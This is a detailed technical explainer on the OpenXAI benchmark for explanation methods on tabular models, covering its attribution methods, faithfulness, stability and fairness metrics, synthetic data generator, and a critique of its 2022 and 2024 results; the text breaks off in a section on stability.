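# OpenXAI: a benchmark for the faithfulness, stability and fairness of post hoc explanations

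## Explanation methods and how they were tested before June 2022

OpenXAI is an open-source framework for testing methods that explain individual predictions of machine-learning models. A group led at Harvard University released it in June 2022 for use on tabular data (rows and columns), such as a bank's file of loan applications. *OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) combines datasets, trained models, six explanation methods and a set of metrics, because researchers had until then tested such methods piecemeal, often on a few examples and without shared code. The weight a good score on those metrics deserves depends on what the six methods compute and on the problems researchers had encountered in earlier tests.

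A bank might use a model to estimate the chance that an applicant will default, and refuse anyone above 40%. If the model is a neural network, a loan officer cannot tell from its thousands of weights why a particular applicant came out at 43%. A post hoc explanation is an account of that one prediction, which a separate method produces after the model is trained. OpenXAI tests feature attributions, which give each input feature (income, loan size, missed payments) a number for its influence on the prediction. The officer might then give the applicant the feature with the largest number as the reason for the refusal.

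### The six methods

Write $f(x)$ for the model's output on an input $x$, and $x_i$ for the value of feature $i$.

- Vanilla Gradients is the partial derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$ at the applicant's own input, the rate at which the output moves as feature $i$ changes.
- Gradient x Input multiplies that derivative by the feature's value: $x_i \cdot \partial f/\partial x_i$.
- SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times over, computes the gradient at each noisy copy and averages: $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \partial f(x+\varepsilon_j)/\partial x_i$, with each $\varepsilon_j$ drawn from a normal distribution of standard deviation $\sigma$.
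- Integrated Gradients starts from a reference input $x'$, often all zeros, and adds up the gradient along the straight line from there to $x$: $(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$.
- LIME makes perturbed copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a small linear model to the results, with more weight on copies close to the original. The coefficients of the linear model are the attributions.
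- SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the features are the players: $\phi_i=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(D-|S|-1)!}{D!}\,[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)]$, where $D$ is the number of features, $S$ runs over all sets of features without $i$, and $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the features in $S$ have known values. The number of sets doubles with every added feature, so in practice SHAP works from a sample of them.

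LIME and SHAP use only the model's outputs, but require many of them. The other four methods need the model's gradients, so they cannot be used on models built from decision trees.

SHAP also needs a way to fill in the features whose values are treated as unknown. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) compares two methods. The first fills in the unknown features as if they were independent of the known ones, and Liu and colleagues recommend it for explaining why a model refused a loan. The second fills in values that usually occur with the known ones. This spreads importance over correlated features, including features the model never uses, so it suits questions about the world better than questions about the model.

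### Sensitivity and contribution

Suppose the bank's model is a logistic regression, in which the log-odds of default are a weighted sum of the features. It has three features on a scale from 0 to 1, with coefficients 2 for missed payments, −1 for income and 0.5 for loan size, and no constant term. The applicant's values are (0.1, 0.9, 0.8). The log-odds come to 0.2 − 0.9 + 0.4 = −0.3, which is a 43% chance of default, and the bank refuses. With zero as the reference input, the six methods give two different answers on the log-odds scale:

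| Methods | Missed payments | Income | Loan size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla Gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Gradient x Input, Integrated Gradients, SHAP | 0.2 | −0.9 | 0.4 |

(LIME lands in the first row if it fits the raw feature values with no penalty on large coefficients.)

Both rows are correct. The first measures sensitivity, so it shows that a small rise in missed payments would move the output twice as far as an equal rise in income. The second measures how much each feature contributed to the change in output between the reference input and this applicant, and its entries sum to −0.3. Missed payments rank first by sensitivity and last by contribution. If the applicant asked what counted most towards refusal, an officer using the first row would say "missed payments" and an officer using the second would say "loan size".

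Contributions also depend on the reference input. Measured against a mid-range applicant at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), they become (−0.8, −0.4, 0.15). Missed payments rank first again, but with the opposite sign, because this person has fewer of them than the mid-range applicant. No method in this example has made an error, but a test that treats one row as the truth will count the other as wrong.

### Faithfulness, stability and fairness

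Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model does, rather than what people find plausible. Tests of explanations for image classifiers often conflated the two by comparing the pixels an explanation highlighted with boxes people had drawn around the object. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, objected that a network may detect cows by the grass they stand on, in which case an explanation that correctly highlighted the grass would fail the test.

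Petsiuk and colleagues instead tested explanations on the model itself. Their deletion test removes pixels in order of attributed importance and tracks the probability of the predicted class. A steep fall suggests a good explanation. The insertion test adds pixels in the same order and looks for a steep rise. The weakness of both tests is that they need a way to remove pixels. For example, pixels revealed on a plain background can form an oval, which the network may classify as a balloon. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore started insertion from a blurred image, which raised the scores of all methods. They used constant values for deletion because a good classifier copes well with small blurred patches. Tabular data have the same problem, since a tester can only "remove" someone's income by replacing it with another number.

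An explanation is stable if it changes little when the input changes slightly. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) measured the stability of an explanation $e(x)$ by the largest value of $\|e(x)-e(x')\|/\|x-x'\|$ over all inputs $x'$ within a small distance of $x$. In one example, a network gave the class "bull mastiff" a probability of 0.7308 for a photograph and 0.7307 for an altered copy that most people could not tell from the original, but the two gradient maps looked very different. LIME and SHAP were generally less stable than the gradient methods.

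Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set no ideal value for this ratio, and they were unsure whether an explanation should be stable when the model is not. Someone debugging a model may want to see the unstable parts. An explanation can also score well for reasons unrelated to how accurately it describes the model. In the logistic regression above, the gradient is the same for every applicant, so its ratio is zero, while the ratio for Gradient x Input can reach 2, yet neither describes the model worse than the other. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that for SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME the ratio cannot exceed the model's largest gradient divided by $2\sigma$. Adding more noise (a larger $\sigma$) therefore guarantees more stability, whether or not the averaged gradient still describes the model near the applicant.

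Explanation fairness means equal explanation quality across groups of people. In *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) imagine a diagnostic model that relies on irrelevant features such as the hospital's name. If the explanations reveal this for male patients but wrongly point to fever and heart rate for female patients, doctors will overrule the model for men but trust it for women. To measure such gaps, they averaged a quality metric within each group and tested the difference. They covered three datasets, two types of model and six explanation methods, the same six as OpenXAI except with MAPLE in place of Gradient x Input. They found significant gaps in 30 of 162 combinations (18.5%).

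Chance alone would produce about eight significant gaps at the 5% level, so the effect is probably real. But it is smaller than it looks, because 11 of the 30 gaps are in sparsity (the number of features with a non-negligible attribution), and Dai and colleagues say that a gap in sparsity may simply reflect a model that uses more features for one group.

One of their metrics also has the problem of the two rows. For logistic regressions, they scored an explanation by the share of its top-K features (the K features with the largest influence) that were also top-K among the model's coefficients. A gradient ranks the features of a logistic regression in the same order as the coefficients do, so Vanilla Gradients and SmoothGrad could not show a gap between groups. The only two significant gaps on this metric were for SHAP and Integrated Gradients, whose attributions depend on each person's own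 values.

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) independently raised the same concern in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*. They measured how closely simple stand-in models, including LIME's, reproduced the original model's predictions, and found differences of up to 7% between groups.

### When explanations disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at three American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-two almost always ran several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the results disagree. They considered explanations to disagree if the top features, their order or the signs of their effects differed. Almost none compared the raw numbers, because the methods produce them on different scales. One interviewee described a loan refusal where bankruptcy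 counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into measures. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of top-K features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement counts only those that also have the same rank in both. The team then compared the six methods that OpenXAI also tests, using four datasets: COMPAS (risk scores for 4,937 criminal defendants, with seven features), German Credit (1,000 loan applicants, with 20 features), a set of news articles, and a set of photographs.

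On the tabular data, Vanilla Gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Gradient x Input with Integrated Gradients, but each method in one pair disagreed with both methods in the other. This is the same split between sensitivity and contribution, and it held for every model on which the gradient methods could run, including logistic regression. So a good part of the measured disagreement, though probably not all of it, is between methods that measure different things. Disagreement was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression, and Krishna and colleagues suspect that the methods go wrong in different ways on complex models. On the news articles, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs. On the photographs, LIME and SHAP, which scored whole patches of an image, ranked the patches almost alike (a correlation of 0.90), while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad,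 which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

To study how people choose between conflicting explanations, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 participants, 12 of them from the earlier interviews, five pairs of conflicting explanations for COMPAS predictions. Participants chose SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it and Gradient x Input in 7.0%. A third of the reasons they gave were about a method's theory or publication date. Another 32% were about intuition, with one participant rejecting an explanation because it "seems unlikely that all features contributed to a positive classification", and 23% were that LIME and SHAP are the methods to use for tabular data. The first and third kinds of reason have nothing to do with the model being explained. Intuition tests whether an explanation is plausible, and a faithful explanation of a badly trained model should look implausible.

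The paper's headline figure, that 86% of participants used ad hoc heuristics or did not know how to resolve such conflicts, is based on the 14 people who reported encountering disagreements in their own work. Seven of them had personal rules of thumb, five had no answer, and two proposed measuring fidelity.

### XAI-Bench, Quantus and the objection of Faber and colleagues

Tools for doing what those two proposed existed. Liu and colleagues had released XAI-Bench in 2021. It generates synthetic data from a known distribution, so a tester can calculate a model's exact average output when some features are unknown. With real data, the tester can only estimate that average. XAI-Bench came with five metrics of faithfulness, and the rankings of explanation methods changed with the metric. On one neural network, breakDown ranked last in closeness to the true Shapley values but first in monotonicity,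 which checks whether features affect the output in the order of their attributed importance. Random attributions scored 0.525 on monotonicity, LIME 0.517 and breakDown 0.562, with a spread of about 0.02 between repeated runs, so the metric barely distinguished any method from chance.

XAI-Bench did not measure stability or fairness, and Liu and colleagues did not use it to test any of the four gradient methods. They also acknowledged that there is likely a gap between synthetic and real data, and said that only trials with people are a foolproof test.

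Hedström, Weber and colleagues released Quantus, a library of metrics, in February 2022. It sorts the metrics into six groups: faithfulness, robustness, localization, complexity, randomization and axiomatic metrics. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025) later used the same groups in its survey. Agarwal and colleagues, who were building the rival OpenXAI, criticized Quantus for having no fairness metrics and no public ranking of methods.

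Agarwal and colleagues had a more serious complaint about synthetic data, which they took from *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, a 2021 study of graph neural networks (models whose inputs are networks of linked points). In it, Faber and colleagues argued that a model may not use the features that generated its training labels. Agarwal and colleagues give a tabular version. Suppose the labels depend on features A and B, but A correlates with C, and B with D. A model can learn to predict from C and D and still be very accurate. A faithful explanation will then name C and D, but a test that uses A and B as the correct answer will mark it wrong. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) reports a real case from a benchmark where the official correct explanation is a house-shaped group of points. A square or a triangle alone also led the model to the correct prediction nearly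 every time.

Agarwal and colleagues object that XAI-Bench can judge explanations by the features that determined the labels, A and B, when the model relies on correlated features, C and D. The objection only partly applies. Liu and colleagues define the true Shapley values by the trained model's outputs, not by the rule that generated the labels. If the tester fills in unknown features independently of the known ones, a model that uses C and D is judged on C and D. If the tester fills them in using their correlations with the known ones, A and B get credit even though the model doesn't use them, and the objection holds. To address this, OpenXAI generates synthetic data with independent features, so that a model cannot use C in place of A.

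## What OpenXAI released in 2022 and how it scores an explanation

Eight researchers built OpenXAI, six of them at Harvard and the others at the University of Tübingen and Carnegie Mellon University. Their funders included the US National Science Foundation, Google, JP Morgan and Amazon. The group released OpenXAI in June 2022 and presented it a few months later at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The first release had one synthetic and five real datasets. Each came with two trained models, a logistic regression and a neural network with two hidden layers of 100 units.

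| Dataset | Rows | Features | The model predicts | Accuracy, logistic regression | Accuracy, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthGauss | 5,000 | 20 | an artificial label | 83.0% | 92.0% |
| German Credit | 1,000 | 20 | good or bad credit risk | 72.0% | 75.0% |
| HELOC | 9,871 | 23 | repayment of a home-equity loan | 72.0% | 74.0% |
| COMPAS | 18,876 | 7 | bail or no bail | 85.4% | 85.0% |
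| Adult Income | 48,842 | 13 | income above $50,000 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 102,209 | 10 | financial distress within two years | 94.1% | 95.0% |

On the real datasets the neural network beats the logistic regression by at most three percentage points, and on COMPAS it does slightly worse. The conference version added two medical datasets after a reviewer complained that the data came from too few domains.

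OpenXAI lets everyone test on the same data and the same model weights. A researcher with a new explanation method loads a dataset and a model, wraps the method in a small class and calls the metrics, which takes a few lines of code. The result can then go on a public leaderboard. There were six leaderboards, one per dataset, and visitors could sort them by any metric. Agarwal and colleagues called them the first public leaderboards for explanation methods.

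The release also fixed the settings of the six methods, and two of those settings affect the scores. OpenXAI runs Integrated Gradients without the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$, so the output is the average gradient along the path. For the loan applicant in the previous section, this average is (2, −1, 0.5), which puts Integrated Gradients in the sensitivity row instead of the contribution row. OpenXAI also limits SHAP to 50 samples per explanation. On German Credit, the 20 features become 60 columns when each category gets its own column, so SHAP has fewer samples than attributions to estimate.

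Agarwal and colleagues count 22 metrics: eight for faithfulness, three for stability and eleven for fairness. The fairness metrics compare results on the other eleven between two groups of people, so there are eleven ways to score a single explanation. Himabindu Lakkaraju, the senior member of the OpenXAI team, also co-wrote the three 2022 papers that most of these eleven come from.

### Agreement with a reference explanation

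Six of the metrics measure ground-truth faithfulness, which is agreement with a reference explanation that counts as correct. Krishna and colleagues had designed these six to measure how far two explanations disagree, without assuming that either was right, and *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) used them the same way. OpenXAI keeps the formulas but treats one of the two explanations as the correct reference. In the reported scores, that reference is the list of a logistic regression's coefficients.

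Four of the metrics look at the top-K features, ranked by size regardless of sign. Feature agreement (FA), for an explanation $E$ and a reference $R$, is

$$FA = \frac{|\text{top}_K(E)\cap \text{top}_K(R)|}{K}.$$

Rank agreement (RA) counts only the shared features that have the same rank, sign agreement (SA) counts only those with the same sign, and signed rank agreement (SRA) counts only those with the same rank and sign.

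In the loan example, the reference is (2, −1, 0.5), so the order by absolute value is missed payments, income, loan size. Gradient x Input gives (0.2, −0.9, 0.4), so the order is income, loan size, missed payments.

| Metric | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FA | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| RA | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SA | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| SRA | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The other two metrics compare whole rankings. Krishna and colleagues meant them for a few features that a user cares about, but OpenXAI applies them to all features. Pairwise rank agreement (PRA) is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order. Here only one of the three pairs, income and loan size, keeps its order, so PRA is 1/3. Rank correlation (RC) is Spearman's coefficient, $1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{D(D^2-1)}$, where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of feature $i$ and $D$ is the number of features. The ranks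 differ by 2, 1 and 1, so RC is 1 − 36/24 = −0.5.

A random explanation would score, on average, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 on FA for K = 1, 2 and 3; 1/3 on RA at every K; 1/2 on PRA; and 0 on RC. So an exact account of what each feature contributed to this applicant's result scores worse than a random explanation on all four metrics.

To avoid choosing a K, Agarwal and colleagues compute FA, RA, SA and SRA for every K, average over the test inputs, plot the averages against K and report the area under the curve. In the 2022 results, explanations that rank all features exactly as the reference does get an FA of 0.857 on COMPAS and 0.957 on HELOC, which are 6/7 and 22/23. Apparently the area runs from K = 1 to K = D, a width of D − 1, and the code then divides it by D, so a perfect match scores (D − 1)/D and the maximum score varies by dataset.

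### Prediction gaps

A neural network has no coefficients that could serve as a reference. For neural networks OpenXAI reports only predictive faithfulness, which it measures by adding a little random noise to some features and recording how far the predicted probability $f(x)$ moves:

$$PGI = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \text{noise on top-}K}\,|f(x)-f(x')|, \qquad PGU = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \text{noise on the rest}}\,|f(x)-f(x')|.$$

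A good explanation should have a high PGI and a low PGU. Both are again areas under the curve over all values of K. PGU is close to an earlier metric from Dai and colleagues, which added noise to every feature outside the top five. PGI adds noise to the top features instead.

Agarwal and colleagues also cite the deletion test of Petsiuk and colleagues as a model, but there is an important difference. Deletion takes a feature away. OpenXAI's default noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, so it only nudges the feature, and the effect of a nudge depends on the slope of the model at that point. Slope is exactly what a gradient reports. For the loan applicant at K = 1, the scores come out roughly as follows:

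| Feature ranked first | PGI | PGU |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments (Vanilla Gradients) | 0.020 | 0.011 |
| Income (Gradient x Input) | 0.010 | 0.020 |

This holds for any logistic regression with continuous features. Noise on the top-K features shifts the log-odds by a random amount with standard deviation $0.05\sqrt{\sum_{i\in \text{top-}K} w_i^2}$, where $w_i$ is the coefficient of feature $i$. This standard deviation is largest when the top-K features have the largest coefficients in magnitude. So PGI is hardly an independent check on ground-truth faithfulness for these models, since both metrics rank the sensitivity row first.

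### Stability relative to input, representation and output

The stability metrics come from Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*. They objected that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's ratio assumes the model treats similar inputs alike. In a toy example, they trained a small neural network to separate two classes of points, then perturbed some of the points slightly. The predicted class never changed, but the hidden-layer values of some perturbed points moved close to those of the other class. A faithful explanation should change for those points, because the model is processing them differently.

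Their remedy was to compare the change in the explanation with three other changes. Write $\Delta(a,a')$ for the size of the percentage change from $a$ to $a'$: divide each entry of $a-a'$ by the matching entry of $a$, and take the norm $\|\cdot\|_p$ of the result. Relative input stability, in the 2022 version, is

$$RIS = \max_{x'} \frac{\Delta(e_x,e_{x'})}{\max(\Delta(x,x'),\ \epsilon_{min})},$$

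where $e_x$ is the explanation at $x$, $x'$ ranges over nearby inputs with the same predicted class, and $\epsilon_{min}$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Relative representation stability (RRS) has the same numerator, with the hidden-layer values $\mathcal{L}_x$ in place of $x$ below:

$$RRS = \max_{x'} \frac{\Delta(e_x,e_{x'})}{\max(\Delta(\mathcal{L}_x,\mathcal{L}_{x'}),\ \epsilon_{min})}.$$

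Relative output stability (ROS) uses the predicted probability:

$$ROS = \max_{x'} \frac{\Delta(e_x,e_{x'})}{\max(\Delta(f(x),f(x')),\ \epsilon_{min})}.$$

The original ROS used the plain difference in logits, the raw outputs before conversion to probabilities. Despite their names, all three measure instability, so lower scores are better.

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues also proved that RIS can't exceed RRS times a constant that depends on how strongly the model's first layers amplify small changes, and that a similar bound links RRS to ROS. On Adult Income, the bound on RIS averaged 233% above the measured value.

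Percentage changes allow comparisons between methods whose attributions have different scales. Suppose the loan applicant's missed payments rise from 0.10 to 0.11, a change of 10%. The Gradient x Input attribution rises from 0.20 to 0.22, also 10%, so the ratio is 1. On the log-odds scale, this ratio is 1 for every logistic regression and every perturbation, because the coefficients cancel. The Vanilla Gradients attribution doesn't change, so its RIS is 0.

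The 2022 results tables report logarithms of the ratios of norms, which is why they contain negative numbers. The captions describe values closer to zero as desirable, which is misleading because the lowest value is the most stable, even when it is far below zero. For example, the perfectly constant gradient has a log ratio of minus infinity, while Gradient x Input has a log ratio of exactly zero.

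ROS has a more serious problem when changes to the inputs cancel out. If the applicant's missed payments rise to 0.11 and income rises to 0.92, the log-odds stay at −0.3. The contributions have changed but the output hasn't, so the denominator falls to $\epsilon_{min}$ and the ratio becomes enormous. Most models with several continuous features have directions in which the inputs can change without changing the output. Since ROS takes the maximum over the whole neighbourhood, its exact value would often depend mainly on $\epsilon_{min}$. In practice a tester samples a limited number of perturbations (50 per input in *Rethinking Stability*), and the score then depends partly on how close any of them comes to such a direction.

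The formulas also divide by each feature's own value, which may be zero. Columns that stand for a single category are mostly zeros. The constant $\epsilon_{min}$ keeps the denominator as a whole from being zero, but it doesn't prevent division by zero in the separate divisions inside it.

### The fairness gap

For fairness, OpenXAI averages a metric $M$ over the people in the majority group and over those in the minority group and compares the two:

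$$\text{gap} = \left|\,\overline{M}_{\text{majority}} - \overline{M}_{\text{minority}}\right|.$$

For German Credit and Adult Income, the groups are men and women. Dai and colleagues had earlier repeated their comparison over five random splits of the data and tested the results for statistical significance. Agarwal and colleagues report the group averages with standard errors and treat a "huge difference" as evidence of unfairness, but don't say how large a difference has to be to count.

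A small gap between groups doesn't show that the explanations are good, since random attributions are equally useless to everyone. A large gap is also hard to interpret for some metrics. In a logistic regression, a small change in the log-odds changes the probability $p$ in proportion to $p(1-p)$. If the model gives most men a probability near 50% and most women one near 10%, that factor is about 0.25 for the men and 0.09 for the women. PGU will then be almost three times as high for men, even if everyone gets the same correct ranking of features. Agarwal and colleagues chose PGU for their published fairness charts.

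### How SynthGauss generates data

Agarwal and colleagues wrote their own data generator, SynthGauss, because of the objection that a model may rely on features C and D when the labels depend on A and B. With the default 20 features and ten clusters, it works like this:

1. Place the ten cluster centres at distance 6 from the origin, each on its own axis: (6, 0, 0, …), (0, 6, 0, …) and so on.
2. For each cluster $k$, draw a mask $m_k$ of zeros and ones. Each feature has a 25% chance of a one, so about five of the 20 features count in any cluster.
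3. For each cluster, draw a weight between −1 and 1 for every feature. This gives the vector $w_k$.
4. For each data point, pick a cluster at random and draw the features from a normal distribution around its centre, with standard deviation 1 and no correlation between features.
5. Multiply the weights by the mask and compute $\pi = 1/(1+e^{-(w_k\odot m_k)\cdot x})$.
6. Take the median of $\pi$ over the whole dataset. Points above the median get label 1 and the rest get label 0, which keeps the two classes equal in size.

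Agarwal and colleagues describe the mask $m_k$ as the correct explanation for every point in cluster $k$. But the mask doesn't rank the features, so scoring ranks against it also requires the weights.

### Theorem 1 and its gaps

In the main text, Agarwal and colleagues say that the design lets them "theoretically guarantee" that any accurate model trained on SynthGauss data will follow the correct explanations. Theorem 1, in the appendix, is weaker. It shows that the *most* accurate model will follow them, assuming that the features are independent, the clusters are well separated, and each cluster has one correct explanation with a clear order of features.

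The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the most accurate model $M$ departs from the correct explanation in some cluster, because it ranks the top features in a different order or includes a feature that the labels do not depend on. The argument is that one can then construct a more accurate model $M'$ that uses the right features in the right order, which contradicts the assumption that $M$ was the most accurate.

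Agarwal and colleagues never construct $M'$, and they give no reason why it would be more accurate. The whole theorem depends on that step, which can fail on SynthGauss itself. Suppose the mask of cluster 3 includes feature 3, with a weight of 0.8. Feature 3 averages 6 in this cluster, so the weighted sum in step 5 averages 4.8, with a standard deviation of about 1.5. The median over the whole dataset corresponds to a sum near zero, so almost every point in cluster 3 has label 1. A model can ignore the other features in the mask, output 1 for the entire cluster, and usually get all of the cluster's roughly 500 points right, in which case no $M'$ can be more accurate there.

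Some version of the theorem is probably still true. In a cluster where both labels are common, the border between them is a flat surface whose tilt depends only on the masked weights. A model that places this border correctly has to use those features in the right proportions, at least near the border.

However, the theorem is about the most accurate possible model, so it does not apply to either of OpenXAI's own models. The cluster and the features completely determine the labels, so the best possible accuracy is close to 100%. The neural network reaches 92% and the logistic regression 83%. The logistic regression could not get close to 100% even in principle, because it has one set of weights and the data have ten sets.

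SynthGauss also doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. The proof defines independence over the whole dataset, but the features are independent only within a cluster. If feature 1 is close to 6, the point almost certainly belongs to cluster 1, so feature 2 is probably close to 0. The linear correlation between the two is only about −0.08, which makes the dependence easy to miss. The dependence matters because a model has to identify the cluster before it can apply the right weights, and only the first ten features indicate the cluster. An accurate model will use them even in clusters where the mask marks them as irrelevant.

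The separation condition requires distances between clusters to be "significantly higher" than distances within them. With 20 features, two points from the same cluster are typically $\sqrt{40}\approx 6.3$ apart, and two points from different clusters $\sqrt{40+72}\approx 10.6$. This only loosely meets the condition, but it matters little because the centres are 8.5 apart and only about one point in 10,000 lies closer to another cluster's centre than to its own.

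The reported scores don't depend on the masks. The main text describes the reference explanations as coming from the data generator, but the appendix defines them as the coefficients of the logistic regression, with one vector for all ten clusters. The results agree with the appendix. Vanilla Gradients has a rank correlation of exactly 1 with the reference on the synthetic data. That would be impossible if the reference were ten different masks, because the gradient of a logistic regression ranks the features in the same order everywhere.

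Using a logistic regression's coefficients as the ground truth answers the objection of Faber and colleagues more simply than SynthGauss does, because the coefficients describe the model rather than the data. But it limits ground-truth faithfulness to logistic regressions, whose coefficients anyone can read without an explanation method.

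## The results of 2022 and the revised results of 2024

In March 2024 Agarwal and colleagues replaced nearly every score in the OpenXAI paper. They labelled the new version "updated results and code" but did not say why the results had changed. Several of the explanations below are therefore inferences from the formulas, the settings and patterns in the scores.

Three conclusions from 2022 changed in 2024. LIME had the best sign agreement in 2022, but the gradient methods beat it in 2024. SmoothGrad went from having the lowest instability to being among the least stable methods. Gradient x Input had some of the smallest gaps between men and women in 2022 and one of the most notable gaps in 2024. The table gives scores for the logistic regressions, with 2022 before the arrow and 2024 after it.

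| Metric | Method | HELOC | Adult Income | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign agreement (higher is better) | LIME | 0.929 → 0.910 | 0.858 → 0.924 | 0.938 → 0.971 |
| | Vanilla Gradients | 0.469 → 1.000 | 0.138 → 0.999 | 0.846 → 1.000 |
| | SmoothGrad | 0.274 → 1.000 | 0.741 → 0.999 | 0.606 → 1.000 |
| PGI (higher is better) | LIME | 0.104 → 0.076 | 0.420 → 0.126 | 0.156 → 0.026 |
| | Vanilla Gradients | 0.131 → 0.076 | 0.297 → 0.124 | 0.149 → 0.026 |
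| | SmoothGrad | 0.177 → 0.076 | 0.485 → 0.124 | 0.202 → 0.026 |
| RIS, logarithm (lower is better) | Vanilla Gradients | 2.12 → 2.75 | 4.09 → 3.75 | −1.38 → −0.01 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 1.40 → 1.25 | 3.49 → 2.61 | −2.00 → −0.78 |
| | SmoothGrad | −3.72 → 10.00 | −3.01 → 11.41 | −4.78 → 8.87 |

For PGI and RIS, only the order of the methods within a year is meaningful. Agarwal and colleagues doubled the standard deviation of the noise for PGI from 0.05 to 0.1, rewrote the RIS formula and retrained the models. Some of the data also changed. For example, COMPAS had 18,876 rows in the 2022 paper and has 6,172 in the revision.

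### Wrong signs in 2022

The 2022 sign agreement of Vanilla Gradients can't be right. In a logistic regression with coefficients $w$ and predicted probability $p$, the gradient is $p(1-p)\,w$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is positive, so every sign should match the reference explanation. Yet on Adult Income the gradient scored 0.923 on feature agreement, the maximum for that dataset, and only 0.138 on sign agreement.

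The likely cause is a mix-up between classes. OpenXAI's models output a probability for each of two classes, and the gradient of one is the negative of the gradient of the other. Suppose the 2022 code explained whichever class the model predicted, while the reference always used the coefficients for one fixed class. Each person's explanation would then have either all its signs right or all its signs wrong, and sign agreement divided by feature agreement would give the share of people with the right signs. This ratio is 49% on HELOC, 15% on Adult Income and 89% on German Credit. HELOC has roughly equal classes, about a quarter of people in Adult Income earn over $50,000, and 70% of applicants in German Credit are good risks. A model that leans towards the larger class would produce ratios like these.

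SmoothGrad seems to have had a different fault. OpenXAI computes it with a function from the software library Captum that returns absolute values by default. If the 2022 code kept that default, every attribution was positive, and the sign agreement reflects only how many of the important coefficients are positive. LIME probably avoided both faults because it explained the same class every time. If so, its lead came from faults in how the other methods were run rather than from better explanations.

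Signs may also explain an inconsistent result for PGI, which measures how much the prediction changes when noise is added to the top-K features. In 2022, Vanilla Gradients and SmoothGrad ranked the HELOC features identically, but their PGI scores were 0.131 and 0.177. PGI uses only an explanation's feature ranking, so the two scores should have been almost equal. They would differ if the code chose the top features by signed value instead of magnitude, because it would then treat features with large negative attributions as unimportant. The code would choose the right features only for SmoothGrad, whose values were all positive.

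LIME's 2022 results fit this guess. Choosing by signed value would lower LIME's PGI where most of the large coefficients are negative and have little effect where most are positive. Judging by SmoothGrad's sign agreement, about 29% of the weight falls on positive coefficients in HELOC and about 80% in Adult Income. LIME had the lowest PGI of the six methods on HELOC and the second highest on Adult Income. In 2024 all three methods in the table have a PGI of 0.076 on HELOC.

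### Why the gradients score 1.000

On HELOC, three methods now have perfect scores on all six metrics of ground-truth faithfulness, because each gives the reference explanation, the coefficient vector $w$, multiplied by a positive number. For Vanilla Gradients, that number is $p(1-p)$. For SmoothGrad, it is the average of $p(1-p)$ over noisy copies of the input. For Integrated Gradients, it is the average along the path from the reference input, because OpenXAI runs the method with the option "multiply_by_inputs" switched off. LIME estimates the same slopes from 1,000 sampled points, so its explanations are close to the reference, with a feature agreement of 0.910.

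SHAP has a feature agreement of only 0.195 on HELOC, and the random explanation has 0.149. The random score would be about 0.5 if Agarwal and colleagues had averaged over every value of K, as they describe. A score of 0.149 is consistent with averaging over only the top quarter of the features, which would mean K from 1 to 6 for HELOC's 23 features. A random explanation shares K/23 of its top-K features with the reference on average, and the mean of K/23 over those six values is 0.152. The same calculation gives 0.192 for Adult Income and 0.133 for German Credit, close to the random explanation's scores of 0.188 and 0.129.

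SHAP does little better than random because it measures contribution, which is roughly the coefficient times the person's own value. If an applicant's value for a feature is zero, the contribution is zero, however large the coefficient. Sampling error is not the main reason. Gradient x Input also measures contribution, and it involves no sampling at all, yet its scores on HELOC are almost the same:

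| Method | Feature agreement | Pairwise rank agreement | Rank correlation | PGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.195 | 0.603 | 0.291 | 0.045 |
| Gradient x Input | 0.205 | 0.599 | 0.291 | 0.046 |
| Random explanation | 0.149 | 0.500 | 0.002 | 0.039 |

Both methods do much better on the synthetic data, where their rank correlations with the coefficients are 0.868 and 0.895. This is probably because a synthetic data point has similar values for most of its features, so multiplying by those values barely changes the order of the features. The scores of SHAP and Gradient x Input therefore depend on how much a data point's values vary from feature to feature, even when the methods work as intended.

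A single setting can greatly change the score of Integrated Gradients for the same model. With "multiply_by_inputs" switched on and zero as the reference input, the method would rank the features of a logistic regression exactly as Gradient x Input does, and its feature agreement on HELOC would fall from 1.000 to 0.205.

Agarwal and colleagues call these findings "illustrative" and say they show how OpenXAI can help identify the limitations of explanation methods. A low score shows that SHAP recovers coefficients poorly, but it is not evidence against using SHAP to learn what each feature added to an applicant's result.

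### Stability and sampling noise

The revised formula for relative input stability compares the change in the whole explanation with the change in the whole input:

$$RIS = \frac{\|x\|_2}{\|e_x\|_2}\,\max_{x'}\frac{\|e_x-e_{x'}\|_2}{\|x-x'\|_2}.$$

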